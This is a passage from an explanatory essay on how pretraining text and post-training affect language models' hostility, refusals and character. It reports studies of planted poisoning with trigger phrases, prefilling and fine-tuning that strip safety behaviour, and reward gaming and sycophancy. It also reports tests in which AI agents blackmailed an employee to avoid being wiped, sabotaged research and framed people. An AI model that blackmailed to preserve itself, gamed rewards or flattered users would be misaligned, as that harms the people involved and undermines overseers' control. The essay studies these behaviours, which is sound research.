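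Changing only the last part of pretraining would be much cheaper. Tice and colleagues found that when they added good examples only in the final 1 percent of training, the finished model chose misaligned actions 15.2 percent of the time, close to the 13.2 percent when they added them throughout. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) also examines how the text in this final stretch of pretraining affects how much ordinary post-training weakens a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

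A null result from a change made late in training would not rule out an effect from a whole corpus. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, reflections added late made models harder to trick into harmful answers but didn't change their choices in moral dilemmas. Adding Tice's documents late was enough, perhaps because they closely resembled many of the test scenarios.

Researchers could train copies of a public base model, such as Olmo 3, on real threads in which people disagree. One copy would get the original threads, and another would get versions in which each poster makes the same argument but describes the other side fairly. After identical post-training, researchers could ask both copies about ambiguous events, such as the spilled coffee. They could also have both copies restate people's views and ask the people who hold those views to judge the results. A third copy, trained on the fair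 versions with an exaggerated claim added to each post, would show whether overstatement carries over separately from suspicion.

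## Experiments that correct the model after pretraining

Most people only use models that have been trained further after pretraining. This post-training can change a model's outward behavior with surprisingly little data. It is less clear how much of what the model learned from web text remains afterward, and in which situations it affects the model's output.

### What post-training rewards

In the later stages of post-training, the model receives a reward for each answer, a number that stands for how good the answer is. Training raises the average reward but penalizes the model for moving too far from its starting point. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give the ideal result of this trade-off:

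P after(answer | prompt) ∝ P before(answer | prompt) × exp(reward / β),

where a larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. Suppose a model would insult the user in 5 percent of its answers to some prompt, and an insult lowers the reward by 5β. The odds of an insult then fall by a factor of about 148, and the rate drops to about 0.04 percent. But if graders give a slightly suspicious answer the same reward as a fair one, the formula leaves the balance between the two unchanged.

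Raters' preferences therefore matter a great deal. In *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) analyzed over 7,500 conversations between people from 74 countries and 21 language models. Each person chose whether to discuss anything they liked, something they valued or something controversial, and rated two to four replies to their opening message. The researchers used Perspective API to score the replies for toxicity and for constructive traits such as compassion.

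Kyrychenko and colleagues combined reasoning and nuance into one measure, which was the best predictor of high ratings. A reply that scored 10 points higher on this measure (out of 100) had a rating about 13 percent higher, while one that scored 10 points higher on toxicity had a rating about 6 percent lower. These percentages follow from the study's coefficients. The researchers instead report 24 percent higher and 5 percent lower, because they divide the effect of moving across the whole scale by ten.

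On average, raters push against hostility, and their taste for nuance should also discourage exaggeration. But a reply that scored 10 points higher on toxicity had about 8 percent better odds of being a person's top choice, or 10 percent in conversations about controversial subjects. This matters because developers often train on which reply won, without recording how much people liked each one. Some people may want a blunt reply in an argument, and the classifier may also have given high scores to replies that only discussed an ugly subject.

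People who wrote toxic messages also gave toxic replies higher ratings, so a model personalized to such users could become ruder.

Training on preference data can also have unintended effects. Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci, an open collection of post-training data from the Olmo 3 project. After training on Dolci's pairs of better and worse answers, the model was more likely than before to help with unsafe requests and to accept users' speculative claims about physics.

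### Eighty examples that changed GPT-3's tone

In 2021, OpenAI researchers Solaiman and Dennison showed that a small dataset can change a model's tone. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, they trained versions of GPT-3 on 80 questions with answers by a professional writer. Seventy covered broad subjects such as history and technology, and the other ten covered topics the model had handled badly, such as what makes a person beautiful.

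On new questions about sensitive topics, the trained models' answers had lower toxicity scores than the original models' answers. Control models trained on 100 extracts from books and Wikipedia scored between the two, so ordinary edited prose also reduced toxicity a little. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, had the highest average toxicity score before training and the lowest afterward. Its accuracy on most tests of ability stayed within 1 percent of the original's.

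The test questions covered the same topics as the guidelines for the training answers, so they can't show how the models behaved on other topics. Solaiman and Dennison also drew their values from US and international human rights law, which they acknowledge reflects a single cultural perspective.

Some stereotypes remained after the training changed the models' tone. When Solaiman and Dennison gave the models unfinished sentences about religious groups, some of the smaller trained models still associated Muslims with terrorism. The old associations may have reappeared because unfinished sentences are closer to pretraining text than questions are.

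### Traces of pretraining after correction

Good behavior learned late can also be easy to lose. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained small open models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behavior, such as safe answers, and then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The models trained on the most good examples deteriorated fastest at first, then more slowly. Ji and colleagues compare this to a stretched spring returning to its resting shape, which stands for the habits formed in pretraining. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models pretrained on more text.

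However, the second round of training taught bad behavior directly, so the models may have learned it from those examples instead of returning to an earlier state. A better test would follow the good training with neutral text. The experiment by Maini and colleagues comes closer because it used harmless math problems, which weakened refusals, but it measured compliance with harmful requests rather than rudeness.

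Safety training may also mainly affect the start of an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave harmful requests to the base version of Llama 2 7B, which had no safety training. It produced harmful answers 69 percent of the time, but only 2 percent when they made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot." Conversely, safety-trained models gave harmful answers more than half the time when the researchers wrote the first several words of a harmful answer for them.

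Qi and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024 and found that training on answers that start badly and then turn into refusals made the protection deeper. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which proposes a defense, still describes shallow safety training as a known weakness of current models. But courtesy has no standard opening as refusals do, so post-training has to make every sentence polite and may change a model's manner more deeply than its refusals.

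The most direct evidence that the effects of pretraining can survive later correction comes from experiments with planted text. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2025), Zhang, Rando and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, replacing 0.1 percent of the text with documents designed to cause a particular behavior. Three of the four behaviors they tried were still measurable after post-training. The simplest, producing gibberish in response to a trigger phrase, persisted even when the planted documents made up only 0.001 percent of the text, about a million tokens.

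One of the persistent behaviors needed no trigger. The planted documents consistently favored one product over another, or stated a falsehood such as that California is larger than Texas, and the finished models favored the same product or claim. A model might pick up a similar skew from web text, and hostile comments could easily make up more than 0.1 percent of a corpus. But unlike forum posts, the planted documents took the form of chats with an assistant and repeated one message without contradiction. The models were also trained on only about 5 percent of the text that the full version of their design would get, so longer training might change the result.

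### Where Claude's safety training had gaps

Anthropic has given the most detailed account of a developer tracing bad behavior to pretraining and trying to correct it. In 2025, it reported that models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in fictional tests. In one test, an AI agent learns from emails that an employee is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless the employee canceled the wipe.

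Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for why the Claude 4 models did this:

- Training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had rewarded such behavior by mistake.
- Training for other abilities had generalized badly.
- Safety training had left gaps, in which Claude fell back on expectations from pretraining.

They think gaps in Claude 4's safety training were largely responsible. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chats without tools. When the model had to act as an agent in a dramatic situation, it may have treated the prompt as the opening of a story and behaved as AIs often do in science fiction.

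Some of the evidence fits this explanation well. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if the safety training applied partly to the character named Claude. Reinforcement learning, which rewards answers the model generates itself, reduced misbehavior even in a model without the new training, which counts against the idea that faulty rewards had caused it. But in the sabotage test, the rate of misbehavior was still quite high under the name Claude, so a change of character can't be the whole explanation.

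### Training on reasons for good behavior

Kutasov and colleagues first tried training Claude on near-copies of the tests. They generated tens of thousands of dilemmas in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, and trained Claude on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI declined to use them. This lowered the rate of misaligned actions from 22 to 15 percent.

They then generated new responses with an added instruction to consider ethics, honesty and human oversight, and removed the instruction before training. The new responses made the same good choices as the old ones but explained them in terms of values. The rate fell to about 3 percent.

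The most efficient examples put the user, instead of the AI, in the dilemma. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and Claude gave thoughtful advice. The table gives averages over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, good choices | 30 million | 15% |
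| Near-copies, with reasoning about values | 29 million | About 3% |
| More near-copies, with reasoning about values | 85 million | About 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |

The quality of the advice mattered more than its subject. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, which describes the values and character Anthropic wants Claude to have. Without that step, the rate was 19 percent.

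The model trained on advice also did best in a broader automated assessment of misaligned behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on near-copies of the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone in that test but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who trained a model to be polite on a standard set of hostile prompts could be similarly misled by its good score on them.

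If reasons also work better than examples for teaching a model to interpret people charitably, a developer could train it on conversations that explain why a late payment might have an innocent cause. This might help more than a much larger set of merely courteous replies. I know of no experiment that has compared the two.

### Stories and documents about well-behaved AI

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change what Claude expected of AI systems in general. They used synthetic document finetuning, the method from the *Social Priors* experiment, to train a base model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. They then trained it briefly on chats. A large set of these documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. These figures cover only blackmail and come from a different starting model, so they aren't comparable with the table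 above.

About 12,000 of the stories portrayed what Kutasov and colleagues call good "mental health," with characters who set boundaries, managed self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations. Although the stories weren't about blackmail or similar temptations, adding them to the other documents reduced misaligned actions by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Such stories might also help with the "criticism spirals" that Askell described, but the tests didn't measure whether Claude became less apologetic or less inclined to expect criticism.

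Claude learned the contents of the constitution better from documents than from chats containing the same information. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that this is because a model is used to learning facts from documents, while a chat in which the Assistant states unfamiliar facts might teach it that the Assistant makes things up.

When the researchers trained several versions of a smaller Claude model with reinforcement learning for harmlessness, the versions that had been trained on the documents kept their advantage. Claude Opus 4.5, the first released model trained with these methods, never took the misaligned action in the tests.

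This approach falls between curating pretraining data and correcting the model afterward. The documents imitate pretraining text, and the model learns from them by predicting the next word, but the developer can train an existing model on them without rebuilding the corpus. The distinction between curation and correction may not matter much, since Tice and colleagues got nearly as much benefit from good examples in the last 1 percent of pretraining as from examples throughout.

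The results make the fallback explanation more plausible, but they don't prove that stories about dangerous AI caused the blackmail, because good stories could help whatever the cause was. Anthropic also tested its own models with its own evaluations, mostly on small and medium-sized versions of Claude. Even Claude Opus 4.5 answered somewhat differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe, so the training hadn't fully made the model take on the character.

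None of these tests measured rudeness or suspicion of users. But if models fall back on pretraining where their safety training has gaps, hostile web text should affect them most in settings unlike an ordinary chat. The matplotlib case, in which a volunteer had just rejected an agent's code, is one example. A developer could test this by comparing how the same model responds to criticism in a chat and as an agent.

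### Limiting what a model infers from bad examples

Sometimes training data is useful except for one bad trait, such as rudeness in otherwise persuasive arguments. Inoculation prompting deals with this by asking for that trait in the training prompts. The developer leaves this instruction out when people use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish," the model later answered other questions in English, often still in capitals. Because the instruction already accounted for the Spanish, the model didn't learn to use it generally.

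This is partly because an instruction to be insulting already makes insulting words more likely, so the training penalty for them is lower and training changes the model less. Tan and colleagues found that the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" nearly eliminated the broad misalignment that three narrow datasets otherwise caused, including the insecure code from Betley and colleagues' experiment.

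Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on online argument in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate study with the same main title. They selected about 24,000 replies that were both persuasive and toxic from Change My View, a Reddit community where people invite others to argue against their opinions. They then trained a base model, Qwen 2 7B, to write such replies.

Four of the five inoculation instructions tested made the trained model less abusive than a comparison model that received a safety instruction only during testing. The fifth, an instruction to write something that would trigger a moderation system, didn't work. Strong wording such as "Write a very mean and disrespectful response" worked better than "Write a harassing response." The four that worked also made replies slightly more persuasive, although the language model that judged persuasiveness may simply have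 given politer text higher scores.

This experiment by Wichers and colleagues is one of the few that trained a model on hostile online argument and tried to keep the hostility out. It suggests that a model can learn from how people argue without copying all of their rudeness. But the benefit may shrink with longer training, and the developer must be able to name the unwanted trait. An instruction during training to assume the worst about the other person might keep the model from learning to read people uncharitably, but the experiment didn't test this.

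The unwanted behavior can also return when a prompt resembles the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. The model later gave misaligned answers when given harmless instructions, such as one telling it to be truthful. It did so especially often when the wording closely matched the instructions xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts.

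The original GPT-4.1 didn't give misaligned answers under that wording, which suggests that a model's training strongly affects how it responds to such instructions. However, Dubiński and colleagues asked general questions and didn't include hateful threads like the ones Grok was answering.

They found similar effects with more ordinary corrections. When GPT-4o was fine-tuned on a mix of 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent good conversations, it behaved well on standard questions but gave misaligned answers 22 percent of the time when the prompt asked for answers formatted like code. Training first on the insecure code and then on 10,000 good conversations worked much better, leaving a rate of about 0.4 percent under the same prompt. Hostile posts are also mixed with other text in pretraining, so a model could behave well on standard questions but become hostile when a prompt resembles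 the threads it learned from.

Later work has tried to reduce this leakage. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) made 36 comparisons using prompts that didn't ask for the unwanted trait, and the version of inoculation that included some clean examples leaked less in all of them. Leakage still occurs when inoculation is moved to midtraining. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which used an invented word to mark bad examples, the misalignment rate rose from 0.21 to 0.51 when a prompt mentioned a quarantine. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic has nevertheless used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, though it only partially protects against models learning to game their rewards.

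Preventive steering applies the same idea to the model's activations. The developer adds the persona vector for an unwanted trait during training and removes it afterward. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the model then doesn't have to shift toward the trait to fit the data.

Bhalla and colleagues compared these methods by planting traits in post-training data. In each experiment, they rewrote the answers to 5 percent of Dolci's prompts to show a trait such as formality or overconfidence. Of the traits they tested, overconfidence is the closest to exaggeration. Inoculation, steering, and subtracting a score for the trait from the reward all substantially reduced how much of the trait the model learned. Removing individual tokens associated with the trait from training worked less well, because a trait like overconfidence is spread across a whole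 answer. A developer who tried to filter exaggeration out of a corpus word by word would face the same difficulty.

### Cost, coverage and the risk of flattery

Correction is much cheaper than changing the pretraining data, but it reaches fewer situations. The table compares the main options.

| Method | Cost | Can the developer undo it? | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the pretraining data | A new pretraining run, or at least its last part | Only by repeating that training | Potentially every situation |
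| Adding documents after pretraining | Tens of millions of tokens in Anthropic's experiments | Yes, by returning to a saved model | Situations the documents don't mention, in Anthropic's tests |
| Training on example answers or ratings | As little as 80 examples for a change of tone | Yes, by returning to a saved model | Most reliable near the examples |
| Inoculation or preventive steering | Little beyond the training already planned | Yes, by returning to a saved model | Only traits the developer can identify |

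Developers can undo a correction that turns out to be a mistake, but other people can also undo corrections the developers want to keep. Qi and colleagues trained the safety-trained Llama 2 7B on 100 harmful examples, and after six small updates its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 to 88 percent. Anyone who can download a model's weights could use similar training to make a civil model hostile. Removing hostile text from the pretraining data might protect a model for longer, but a model that never learned about hostility could also be worse at recognizing it.

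Correction can also go too far. Graders who reward pleasant answers may teach a model to flatter, and the tests of finished models found more sycophancy than hostility. Wichers and colleagues showed how easily this can happen when they trained a small model on conversations about math problems in which the user proposed a correct solution and the assistant praised it before working through the problem. Every answer in the data was accurate, but the model learned to agree with users who were wrong.

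Inoculation reduced this effect when the added instruction was "Behave as if the above solution is correct." It was much less effective when the instruction began with "Respond" instead of "Behave." A developer would first have to notice that training on the data produced flattery, and then test each wording.

Training a model to read people more charitably carries the same risk. If every training example gives the absent flatmate an innocent reason for paying late, the model may also excuse a flatmate who has lied about the rent for a year. The training would need some cases where suspicion is justified, and the tests should count unfair accusations and unfounded excuses separately.
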